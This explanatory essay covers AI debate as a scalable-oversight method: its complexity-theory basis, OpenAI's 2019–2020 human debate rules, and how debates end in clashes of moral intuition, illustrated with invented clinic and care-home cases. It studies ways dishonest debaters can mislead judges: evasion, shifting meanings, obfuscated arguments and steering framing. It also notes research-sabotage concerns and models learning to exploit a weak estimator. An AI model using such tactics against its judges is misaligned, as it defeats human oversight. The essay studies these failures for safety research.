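# Debate as a way to locate disagreement when it ends in a clash of intuitions

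## Debate between AI models and the questions it cannot settle

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people who have to check their work. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Training then rewards the model that won. Debate is one of several methods that researchers call scalable oversight. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes their common idea as turning harder problems into easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

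A judge is responsible only for the verdict in a single debate. An overseer is the person or institution responsible for an AI system, and acts on what it learns from debates. For example, a safety team deciding whether to deploy a model is an overseer, and it may employ hundreds of judges. The distinction matters because an overseer can sometimes learn something from a debate even when the verdict is worthless.

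Debates are most likely to end in a clash of intuitions when they concern moral and philosophical questions. Debaters can reduce an argument to one last disputed claim and find that some people intuitively see it as true and others as false.

### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a zero-sum game in which two models see a question and state their answers. The models then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "pick the side that said the most useful true thing". Whether the game rewards honesty depends on whether lying in it is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where lying is harder, a model trained to win should learn to be honest, because an equally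 strong opponent is rewarded for exposing anything false.

In the holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither discusses the beaches, the summer temperatures or the case for Hawaii. The full reasons for the right answer form an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only the branch that two strong players think will decide the question.

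Counting primes shows more clearly why one branch can be enough. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. There are six, but Alice claims seven. She has to say how many are below 8 and correctly answers four, so she must claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob points to that upper half. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to the last four numbers, then to the last two, until Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3 and declares Bob the winner.

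The judge reached the right verdict without counting the primes below 16. Correct counts for two halves cannot add up to a wrong total, so Alice's error had to be in one of the halves at every step, and Bob could tell which by counting. For a billion numbers, about thirty halvings would narrow the dispute to a single number. This is the simplest form of recursive narrowing, in which the debaters choose one disputed sub-claim, debate only that, and repeat.

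Irving and colleagues connected the idea to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In their analysis, a program $H$ replaces the human judge and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. If a single model offers a solution $x$ to a question $q$ and $H$ checks it, the procedure can answer questions of the form $\exists x\; H(q,x)$, "there is an $x$ that passes the check". These questions make up the class NP, which contains problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, like jigsaw puzzles. If an opponent replies with $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$, meaning that Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially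 with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A judge capable only of quick checks could therefore, in principle, supervise players whose reasoning is too complex to check quickly.

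They call these arguments only analogies. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is limited but makes no errors.

Their one machine-learning experiment also relied on factual evidence. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a handful of pixels. Two players, one of them lying, each claimed a digit and took turns revealing a pixel of the image. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not forge one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters, when the liar had to commit to one false digit from the start. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Irving and colleagues consider some evidence of this kind a requirement, since nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays covered.

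### What the last claim has to be like

The endpoint is the last claim the debate narrows to, and the judge gives the verdict on that claim. In the prime example, it is "15 is prime". The holiday debate has a looser stopping rule, continuing until it reaches a statement that the human can judge correctly. By "correctly", Irving and colleagues mean that the losing side no longer believes another statement would change the human's mind, and resigns.

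Those are two conditions. For a primality check, they nearly coincide. In other cases, one can be met without the other, because a debate may end when neither debater can say anything more that would move the judge, even though the judge is wrong or the question has no right answer.

The theorem avoids this problem because it states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can *choose* a suitable program $H$ as the judge. The chosen program cannot be wrong about the last step, since its outputs are part of what defines the correct answer. A human judge, however, already has opinions. If two people hold opposite convictions about some moral premise, optimal play in the same game may produce opposite verdicts, each the correct value of the game for that judge.

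More recently, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) state the assumption openly in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant inside a company will not sabotage its research. Here too, people judge only the final sub-problem. The argument requires what they call good human input, meaning that people's answers to the questions that reach them must reward correct claims reliably enough. They confine the assistant to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements. This restriction is sensible for a safety argument, but it leaves the excluded questions without a method.

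A weaker requirement would be that human judges are right on average. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models human answers as random draws at the leaves of the tree of argument, where the protocol has to withstand both noise and systematic error. Asking more people averages out the noise but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share, such as a common but false moral conviction.

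Experiments give a further reason for caution. Buhl and colleagues summarised the results in 2025: debate had improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but not when there was little or no such gap. A dispute over a moral premise looks more like the second case, because the debaters may know more arguments than the judge but have no text to quote that the judge cannot see.

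### Why philosophy strains the assumption

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, describes much of philosophy as extending concepts to cases that ordinary use never had to deal with. For example, one person proposes that knowledge is justified true belief. Another describes someone who reads the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. That belief is true and justified, but most people feel that it is not knowledge.

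That feeling is an intuition, a judgement that a claim is true or false, made without basing it on a further argument. Carlsmith describes philosophers as giving intuitions real but finite weight. A strong intuition can lead them to reject a principle, and a simple, attractive principle can lead them to discard an intuition. They hope to reach a "reflective equilibrium", in which principles and judgements about cases fit together as well as possible, though he adds that philosophers may end up endorsing different fits.

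Weighing many considerations is awkward for a method that works by following one branch of an argument. If a total is wrong, some part of it must be wrong, but two people can accept every consideration on a list and still disagree about how much each one counts. Irving and colleagues considered letting a debater summarise the evidence and the opponent attack any element of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations combine by something like addition, but they were unsure whether it works in general. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar doubt about debate on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, arguing that existing protocols have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence. Intuitions are probably correlated too. Ten judgements about rescue cases may all come from one conviction, in which case they should not be counted as ten independent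 pieces of evidence.

Carlsmith compares philosophy with other work that is hard to test, such as forecasting or arguing that a new model is safe to release. Nobody can grade a ten-year forecast today, but people can grade shorter or older forecasts and learn whose methods to trust. Philosophers, especially in ethics, never get this kind of empirical feedback. Their opinions sometimes converge, but that doesn't show that the consensus is right.

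Some questions may have no correct answer. Carlsmith's example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He thinks it unclear whether existing moral practice has a single right extension to that case. People may still care a good deal which extension an AI system adopts, because one of them is in some sense theirs.

He thinks many philosophical mistakes are survivable, since people make them all the time. He worries more about cases such as manipulation. In those cases, a very capable system would have to decide which ways of influencing a person are acceptable, and the way it puts the question to that person may already determine the answer. He concludes that getting good philosophy from AI systems could be harder than getting other conceptual research, but that most of the same tools apply, including scalable oversight.

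Wei Dai, who has written about philosophy and AI safety for years, commented on Carlsmith's essay that it understates the difficulty. He found scalable oversight underwhelming on the public evidence, and wrote that its techniques "seem to face unique difficulties when it comes to philosophy". He did not specify those difficulties, but his nearby objections suggest them. He doubts that current tools can make up for philosophy's lack of any ultimate trustworthy grounding. He also argues that much of human philosophy has to be wrong, given how much people disagree, even within a single tradition. If so, an overseer's choice of judge for a philosophical question partly determines the answer.

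Dai contrasted philosophy with mathematics in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). A proof ends a mathematical dispute, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing flaws. He suggested that there may be no fixed number of rounds that settles every philosophical problem. This conjecture, drawn from the history of philosophy, is about arguments that never stop coming, whereas two debaters with opposed intuitions have run out of arguments. The two situations are compatible, so a clash of intuitions may look final only because nobody has yet thought of the argument that would move one side.

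There is little direct evidence on any of this. Irving and colleagues granted that a person could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions. They asked whether arguments would move human judges away from initially mistaken moral sentiments, and proposed experiments to find out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses the part of that question about prior beliefs, using questions with known answers. The results for AI judges were mixed. When the experimenters assigned no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

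Measuring that sort of accuracy requires ground truth, a known correct answer against which to check a verdict. Unlike most earlier experiments, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have a known correct answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies models that learn from AI feedback, leaves extending debate to fuzzy tasks without automatic evaluation for future work, though scalable oversight would be most useful on those tasks.

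### A verdict and a location

Suppose two models debate Carlsmith's question about the pigs. They may soon agree that pigs feel pain, that the experiments would save patients, and that no other method would work as well. But they may still disagree about whether equal suffering matters equally, no matter who undergoes it. One side treats this claim as obvious and the other treats it as obviously false, and neither has a further argument that moves the other. They agree on the facts and on what the words mean, so the debate ends in a clash of intuitions.

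The judge can still name a winner, but the verdict now reflects little more than the judge's own intuition about equal suffering. The overseer could have asked the judge about that intuition at the outset, but did not yet know that this was the question to ask.

So a debate can locate a disagreement as well as produce a verdict. A crux is a claim such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their conclusion. If the claim about equal suffering is a crux for both sides, and both have identified it as one, the debate has located their disagreement, even if no one ever settles it. The overseer can then stop paying for research into how much pain pigs feel. An overseer who already holds a firm view about equal suffering can work out what follows for the experiments without having to trust either model about the rest.

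The formal results concern the verdict and do not guarantee that a debate will correctly show where two positions diverge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can secure a correct verdict and locally accurate statements without controlling what else the transcript conveys. The paper is concerned with truthful evidence framed to steer the reader. The same problem could affect where the disagreement appears to lie, because debaters could present a convenient premise as the main point of dispute without saying anything false.

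Irving and colleagues allow for debates that cannot reach an answer. The judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, as Alice might by arguing that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. This protects the overseer from a false verdict, but may not reveal why the debate could not be settled. The value of recursive narrowing that ends in a clash of intuitions therefore depends on whether the debaters' final claim is really where their positions diverge, and whether knowing this helps the overseer make a better decision.

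## How repeated narrowing finds the point of disagreement

When two players argue about how many primes a range contains, the one who is right can always point to a half of the range that the other has miscounted. Arguments in ordinary language are harder to divide this way. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried to make narrowing work on them, with people standing in for the AI models. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting rules. Two debaters who understood a problem well argued before a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a worse answer by any means that might work.

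### Why the team gave up free text

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time, and workers hired online judged the transcripts. The team later brought in smarter, more motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but their verdicts were still unreliable.

The main problem was that debaters evaded questions. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating the most persuasive parts of their case instead of closing in on the point where they disagreed.

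In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described a listener who hears two physicists each say that the other's argument contains a flaw. The listener can't tell which alleged flaw to look into, however carefully they follow, but the debaters usually can. A good set of rules would therefore use the debaters' knowledge to choose where to look and stop either of them from changing the subject.

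By this stage, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with a debate. This was a target, and the debates they were running still failed in ways that were easy to find. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that demand careful use of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

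The team chose questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. They also wanted each question to have one answer that was clearly right to anyone who understood the problem, but no single decisive argument for it. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what the toy springs did, but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation. Other questions turned out to be vague enough to support a second answer.

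These are sensible standards for testing whether debate rewards honesty, but they exclude the cases where a clash of intuitions is most likely. The experiments can therefore show how narrowing finds an error, but not what happens when there may be no error to find. Barnes told Filan that much human argument rests on intuitions whose origin is unclear even to the people who have them. She hoped AI models might do better, because debate would train them to reason in ways they can explain. That hope seems more reasonable for a hunch about physics, which comes from working through many problems, than for a conviction about what people owe each other.

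### The rules, round by round

The 2019 rules replaced free text with a fixed sequence:

1. Both debaters make an argument at the same time, each consisting of two to four claims. The argument and the statement it supports must fit into 250 characters.
2. Both debaters then object to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. They can object to a particular claim or to the way the claims are supposed to support the conclusion.
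3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection they receive. A conceded objection becomes part of their own argument. By challenging one, they agree to let the whole debate turn on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round. One debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection. A depth limit, set at the start, falls by one.
5. The debate ends when the depth limit reaches zero or no challenged objection is left. The judge reads the final round, using earlier rounds only for context, and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

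The debaters move simultaneously because the team had noticed that setting the framework gave a debater an advantage. A dishonest debater could break a problem down wrongly and then make only true statements within that breakdown. An honest opponent who spent the debate attacking the breakdown did worse than one who also built their own argument.

The choice between conceding and challenging matters most for locating a disagreement because it records what the two sides agree on. Many later experiments have no such step. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters write three rounds of free text under instructions not to concede or abandon their assigned statement. Such a transcript may help a judge choose an answer, but a reader has to guess which points the debaters would have conceded. What the judge decides also varies. Under one judge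 prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge decides only whether the first debater's original answer is correct, while under the 2019 rules the judge never has to form a separate view of the original question.

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims, so the judge may treat anything both debaters agree on as true. They defend this as a way of setting incentives, arguing that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under these assumptions, it doesn't matter much how the judge behaves when both debaters lie. They don't discuss a debate in which neither debater is lying, which is what a clash of intuitions would normally be.

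Concessions are also hard to interpret. If a debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge is supposed to assume that each objection would probably have succeeded. The team was fairly sure that this assumption was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising even a weak objection, as long as its chance of success is above 10%. The honest debater gains by challenging the objection only if debating it is safer than conceding it and carrying on. An honest debater might therefore concede a point they think is false because contesting it isn't worth the risk, so an overseer who reads concessions as shared beliefs will sometimes be mistaken.

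### Claims that change their meaning under attack

Once the team introduced recursive narrowing, ambiguity became a serious problem. In their own example, a dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and defends this by claiming that there are five up to 10, when there are four. To reach five, the debater counts 2, 3 and 5, then claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". This is true if "between" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the claim is false, because only 7 is left.

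In general, the dishonest debater says that $X$ is true and that $X$ implies $Y$, but $X$ is true on one reading and implies $Y$ only on another, false reading. The debater claims to have meant the true reading if the opponent attacks $X$, and the false one if the opponent attacks the step from $X$ to $Y$. People call this the motte-and-bailey fallacy when someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under pressure.

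Something like this happened in the iceberg debates, where one debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the whole object including the air, or only the ice that remains. The remaining ice does displace more water than before, but the total displacement doesn't change, so nothing spills. The honest debater had trouble explaining this to a judge in a couple of hundred characters. Narrowing makes such confusions more likely because it separates a small piece of an argument from the context that made its meaning clear.

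The team addressed this with cross-examination. Whenever a debater writes something, the system saves a copy of that debater at that moment. The opponent can later question the copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate. In the iceberg case, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. If the copy answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step to water spilling over. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air leaves instead of sinking. The honest debater can ask the question about ten times and show the judge any contradictions between the copies' answers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same method as erasing the opponent's memory of the current context and asking it to commit to whether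 a proposition is true or false.

The team could not save a copy of a human debater to question later, so they had to approximate one. If a debater gave an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the two debaters could go back to that statement, fix its meaning and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another version, which Barnes and colleagues had not yet tried when they wrote up the rules, debaters would work in teams of two. One partner would stay outside the room and later answer the question knowing only the earlier part of the debate.

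The theory explains why asking for clarification during the debate isn't always enough. Suppose the dishonest debater makes a false claim about the final state of a computation that runs for $2^n$ steps, and describes its state halfway through. If each state is short enough to write out, the honest debater can see which half contains the error and attack it. If a state is too long for the judge to read, the halfway description is vague, but at the start the honest debater can still work out which half to attack by asking one question. Exactly one halfway state follows from the beginning of the computation, and a different one leads to the false ending. These states differ in at least one bit, so asking about that bit reveals which half contains the error.

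After two or more moves, the debaters are arguing about a stretch in the middle of the computation, and the descriptions of its beginning, midpoint and end are all vague. Each description may have exponentially many readings, so no manageable number of questions will reveal which half is wrong. Copies saved at the start of the game solve this. Their answers can't depend on the branch the debate later took, so questioning them is like consulting a complete list of states that the dishonest debater wrote down in advance. This extends the questions that optimal play can answer from those in PSPACE to all those in NEXP, a class of problems whose proposed solutions may take exponentially long to check.

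This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find, and that they had no remedy for this.

### From true claims to better answers

The team kept changing the rules during 2020. In August, Barnes asked for volunteers who were good at argument and deception and believed they could beat the trained honest debaters (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). By then the judges had five minutes and saw only the final round.

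One change dealt with endpoints that are hard to call true or false, such as "the king of France is bald" when France has no king. Barnes and Christiano had the debaters offer rival answers to a question, and the judge decided which was better. They also found that a debater could mislead with a set of individually correct claims, because the opponent had to pick one claim to narrow down on and would find nothing wrong with it. So they added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported when taken together, and the opponent could choose to debate that.

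The rules had to treat probabilities separately, because debaters who care only about winning can benefit from overconfidence. Suppose the honest estimate for a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim turns out true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest debater looks slightly better. The revised rules use a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities and heavily penalizes the overconfident debater in the rare cases when the claim is false.

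The team also added a small score penalty for choosing where to narrow. Without it, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same pointless question and force a draw. A debater who knows where the opponent's mistake lies can accept the penalty, because they will regain the lost points when they reach the mistake. If neither debater will accept it, the debate ends. A clash of intuitions would probably look like this from the outside, with both debaters thinking they would gain nothing by going further.

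Barnes told Filan that when a debate asks for the "better" answer, a debater can argue that an answer is better because the judge will act more ethically after accepting it. She compared this to student debate competitions, where teams sometimes argue that the judges have a moral duty to vote for them. She doubted that rules should forbid such appeals, since questions about what someone should do could hardly be debated without them. But if they are allowed, the judge's values affect the verdict even when the debaters began with what looked like a question of fact.

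### One endpoint out of 1,024

If a claim rests on four sub-claims, each of those rests on four more, and so on to a depth of five, the argument has $4^5 = 1{,}024$ endpoints. In the general notation of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), an argument with $q$ sub-claims per claim and depth $d$ takes $q^d$ queries to check completely. A debate involves five choices and reaches one endpoint, and the debaters state 20 of the argument's 1,364 sub-claims. If each endpoint took a judge ten minutes, checking all of them would take about 171 hours.

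Splitting each claim into two instead of four would not save the debaters any work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) splits a computation of $T$ steps in two at every level, for $\log_2 T$ levels. With 1,024 steps, a debate would need ten choices between two sub-claims instead of five choices among four, so the debaters would state 20 sub-claims either way. For human judges, the 250-character limit is probably a stronger reason to keep the number of claims small.

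A judge can infer something about the other 1,023 endpoints from one only because an opponent was looking for the weakest. Barnes told Filan that a single transcript should not convince anybody by itself. It is convincing only if we assume that the unchallenged claims were correct, which is reasonable only if a capable opponent would have challenged any that were wrong.

For a verdict, one decisive error is enough. Two positions can differ in several places, though. If Alice challenges three of Bob's objections, only one becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. The other two objections remain in dispute, and no one examines them. An overseer who wants to know where the positions part should therefore note every challenged objection, or run further debates on the ones that were left behind. (The 2019 team never settled how to choose among them. In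 its tests the dishonest debater chose, to make things as hard as possible for honesty, and a debater who wants to win may have reasons to avoid the most revealing branch.)

Whether an endpoint is a crux also depends on how the sub-claims combine. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the parties agree in advance on a simple procedure that turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim above them. If that claim holds only when every sub-claim is true, one false sub-claim makes it false. But the procedure might instead follow the majority, as when someone accepts a finding because most published papers support it. With five papers, a dispute about the fifth changes nothing if the debaters agree that the other four support the finding, but it decides the answer if they agree that the other four are evenly split. So the debaters can't tell whether a disputed paper is a crux by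 looking at that paper alone. Moral arguments seldom come with an agreed procedure like this.

There is little evidence on whether trained models would narrow well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried a newer form of recursive debate on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Another, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability, and the prover continues with the one whose probability it thinks is most wrong. This design is attractive for locating disagreements because it records a probability for every sub-claim along the path. In their experiment, however, the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training finds, and not only a lack of scale. They may be right,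 but their starting models had only about one billion parameters, very few by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about what stronger models would do.

### An invented example

Some arguments are closer to a chain than to a tree. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives a formal model of cross-examination in which one debater makes a series of claims, and the other accepts each one or stops to dispute it. The debaters agree on every claim before the disputed one. The following invented debate has this form.

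A clinic uses an AI assistant to remind patients about their medicine. One patient has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets, and a plain reminder with the relevant figures had no effect. The assistant could send her a message that is true but written to frighten her, describing what a severe stroke does to a person. Alice argues that it may send this message, and Bob disagrees. They follow the 2019 rules, except that a debater may withdraw an objection after hearing the reply.

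Alice first claims that the message is true. Bob objects that the risk it mentions comes from a study of people twenty years older than the patient. Alice concedes this and replaces the figure with the lower one for the patient's age. Bob then accepts that the message is true.

Alice then claims that the message will benefit the patient. Bob objects that frightened people sometimes stay away from doctors. Alice points to the patient's record, which shows that two earlier scares each brought the patient back to the clinic and kept her on the tablets for months. Bob withdraws the objection.

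Alice and Bob next consider the claim that the patient would approve of the message afterwards. Bob suspects that she would approve only because she was still afraid. Alice replies that the clinic once sent this patient a similar letter. Six months later, a nurse told her exactly how and why the clinic had chosen its wording, and she said she was glad they had sent it. She did not say what the clinic should do in future, so Alice can't argue that she agreed to the new message in advance. Bob withdraws this objection too.

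Alice concludes that an influence is legitimate if it is truthful, beneficial and approved of afterwards. Bob objects that it also matters how the influence works on a person. Alice challenges this objection, which becomes the subject of a new round.

Alice and Bob first clarify their terms. Bob questions a saved copy of Alice, which says that by "legitimate" she meant that the message does the patient no wrong, not merely that the law permits it. Alice asks a copy of Bob what he meant by "how the influence works". The copy says that a message can give someone a reason to weigh up, or it can produce a fear that would move them whatever they thought of the reason. Both agree that this message would work through fear, since the patient ignored the same facts when the clinic stated them plainly.

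Alice then argues that the patient can't have been wronged if she knows everything and has no complaint. Bob says people can be glad of a result and still have been manipulated when someone should have reasoned with them. He describes a variation where the clinic sends the plain reminder with a sound too faint to notice, which makes the patient anxious as she reads. She would approve of that afterwards too. Bob thinks this is plainly wrong, and that the frightening message is wrong for the same reason. Alice finds the sound odd but doesn't think it wrongs the patient. They keep trying new cases, and each time they disagree in the same way.

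The 2019 rules would allow the debate to end here, but they don't test whether the last claim is a crux. Alice could come to believe that the route matters, yet think that fear of a real danger is a good route, and so still support the message. Bob therefore asks her copy whether she would support this message if the route mattered, and it answers that she would oppose it. Bob's copy says that he would allow the message if later approval were enough. The claim is a crux for both of them, because changing their mind about it would change their answer.

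The transcript now holds the following:

| Content | How it stands |
|---|---|
| The message is true, with the figure for the patient's own age | Conceded by Bob after Alice's correction |
| The message will benefit the patient | Conceded by Bob |
| The patient would approve of it afterwards, knowing how and why the clinic wrote it | Conceded by Bob |
| The message works through fear | Agreed by both |
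| Fear will keep the patient away from the clinic | Objection abandoned by Bob |
| Her approval would only be the fear still at work | Objection abandoned by Bob |
| Later approval is enough to make a truthful, beneficial influence legitimate, whatever route it works by | Disputed |

The debaters agree on the conceded entries, but those entries may still be false. Two copies of one model may share a mistake about how patients react to fear, and then neither would object to it. The clinic can check some of the conceded entries against its own records, but it can't check the disputed claim that way.

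A judge who followed the 2019 instructions would have to assume that only one debater was honest, and would look for a sign of which one. There is no such sign, so the judge would again decide by their own intuition.

The point of disagreement also depends on the facts of the case. Another patient might resent such a letter after learning how the clinic wrote it. Bob would then dispute Alice's claim about approval and win on that point, without either debater having to say whether the route matters.

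## Telling a clash of intuitions from other endpoints

Two debaters can stop persuading each other for reasons other than a clash of intuitions. They may lack a fact, use a word differently, or differ slightly on so many points that no single claim separates them. A transcript may not show the reason, since both sides end up repeating themselves in every case. The overseer needs to know it because someone can look up a missing fact, but research won't settle a clash of intuitions.

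In an invented case, a care home gives residents with dementia a furry robot that moves and purrs. One resident believes it is a live animal and is calmer when she holds it. Alice thinks it is permissible for the home to let the resident keep the robot, and Bob thinks it is not. Their debate could end in four ways.

| Endpoint | What Alice and Bob still dispute | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked fact | Whether residents become distressed when they notice that the animal never eats | Ask both what they would conclude from each possible answer |
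| Difference in word use | Whether the staff are "deceiving" her | Ban the word and see whether they can still state a disagreement |
| Clash of intuitions | Whether it is bad for her to be happily mistaken | Compare cases that differ only in whether she is mistaken |
| No single point | Ten or so considerations, each of which they weigh a little differently | Suppose that they settle one consideration at a time, and see how far their conclusions move |

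### Facts that nobody has checked

Before anyone collects data, each debater should say what they would conclude from each possible result. If Bob would accept the robot as long as residents never became distressed, and Alice would take it away if they did, then whether residents become distressed is a crux for both, and a small study might end the debate. If Bob would object whatever the study found, the debaters should narrow the debate to a different question.

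This works only if both sides agree on how to check. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), Fogelin imagines two people who disagree about which of two baseball players hit more triples last year. They can look it up, and someone who rejected the record book would not be worth arguing with. He also quotes Wittgenstein's example of people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. We might not agree with them on how to check even a question of fact.

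Sometimes the available evidence can't settle a question of fact. Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, describes two people who disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1955 and find that two equally trusted sources give different answers. He thinks both should suspend judgement until they learn more, regardless of which source each of them read first. If an event happened so long ago that no evidence survives, people may have to suspend judgement permanently, but their dispute is still about a fact.

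Hunches about facts are easier to mistake for a clash of intuitions. Barnes and Christiano noticed that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer that they could not defend to a layperson, step by step, in a reasonable time. Their confidence may come from experience with many similar cases. Two such experts can disagree and run out of arguments even though the question has a factual answer. As with forecasts, an overseer can test their hunches on similar questions with known answers, such as which earlier residents became distressed.

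### Banning the disputed word

Alice and Bob might instead get stuck on whether the staff are deceiving the resident. Alice says deceiving someone means telling them something false, and the staff have told the resident nothing. Bob says deceiving someone includes letting them go on believing something false.

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some expression means. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether he has gone round the squirrel. He has if "going round" means passing to the north of it, then the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people draw that distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

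Asking for definitions often fails, because many words don't have a clear one. Chalmers therefore recommends what he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word on which the two sides still disagree, where this disagreement is part of the original one and isn't itself about words.
3. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If they find none, it was, with one exception.

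People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can still disagree about whether he used the knife without using the word "murderer", but those arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet".

For questions of the form "What is X?", he replaces the word with numbered versions. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants (freedom-1), and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices (freedom-2). If they agree that freedom-1 brings a modest kind of moral responsibility and is somewhat valuable, and that freedom-2 would be worth more, they were probably arguing about a word. If they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, they have found a clearer question to debate.

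The second step of the method comes close to a search for a double crux. Chalmers suggests that a smaller disagreement is part of a larger one if agreeing that the smaller claim is true would lead reasonable people to agree that the larger one is true, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to agree that the larger one is false. For yes-or-no questions, that is a double crux. But he adds that the smaller claim must not settle the larger one only by settling what a word means. For example, two people might let the president of the astronomical society decide what "planet" means, and disagree about who the president is. Agreeing on who the president is would settle their argument about Pluto, but only by fixing the meaning of "planet". A claim can therefore pass the usual test for a crux even though the original dispute was verbal.

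In the care home case, Alice and Bob still disagree when they can't use the word "deceive". Alice can say that the staff may let the resident go on thinking that the robot is alive, and Bob can deny it. If the home has a written rule against deceiving residents, somebody has to decide what the rule covers, but that is a separate question.

The method can also expose false agreement. Alice and Bob might agree that the robot must not "harm" the resident, while Bob counts a false belief as a harm and Alice counts only distress. So an overseer should try banning words in the claims the debaters agree on as well as in the disputed one.

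Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected to the original debate proposal that debaters might focus on definitions. He imagined a photograph of an animal that is genetically a cat but looks and behaves like a dog. Alice calls it a cat and Bob calls it a dog, though they agree about every fact. Each can win only by getting the judge to accept a convenient definition, preferably one that feels natural. Armstrong saw a similar weakness in the example of a traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali. Depending on the debate, she might end up convinced that she had always been an explorer or that she had always been a student of history. A losing debater could call the question ambiguous, but the two sides would then compete to persuade the judge that it was or wasn't.

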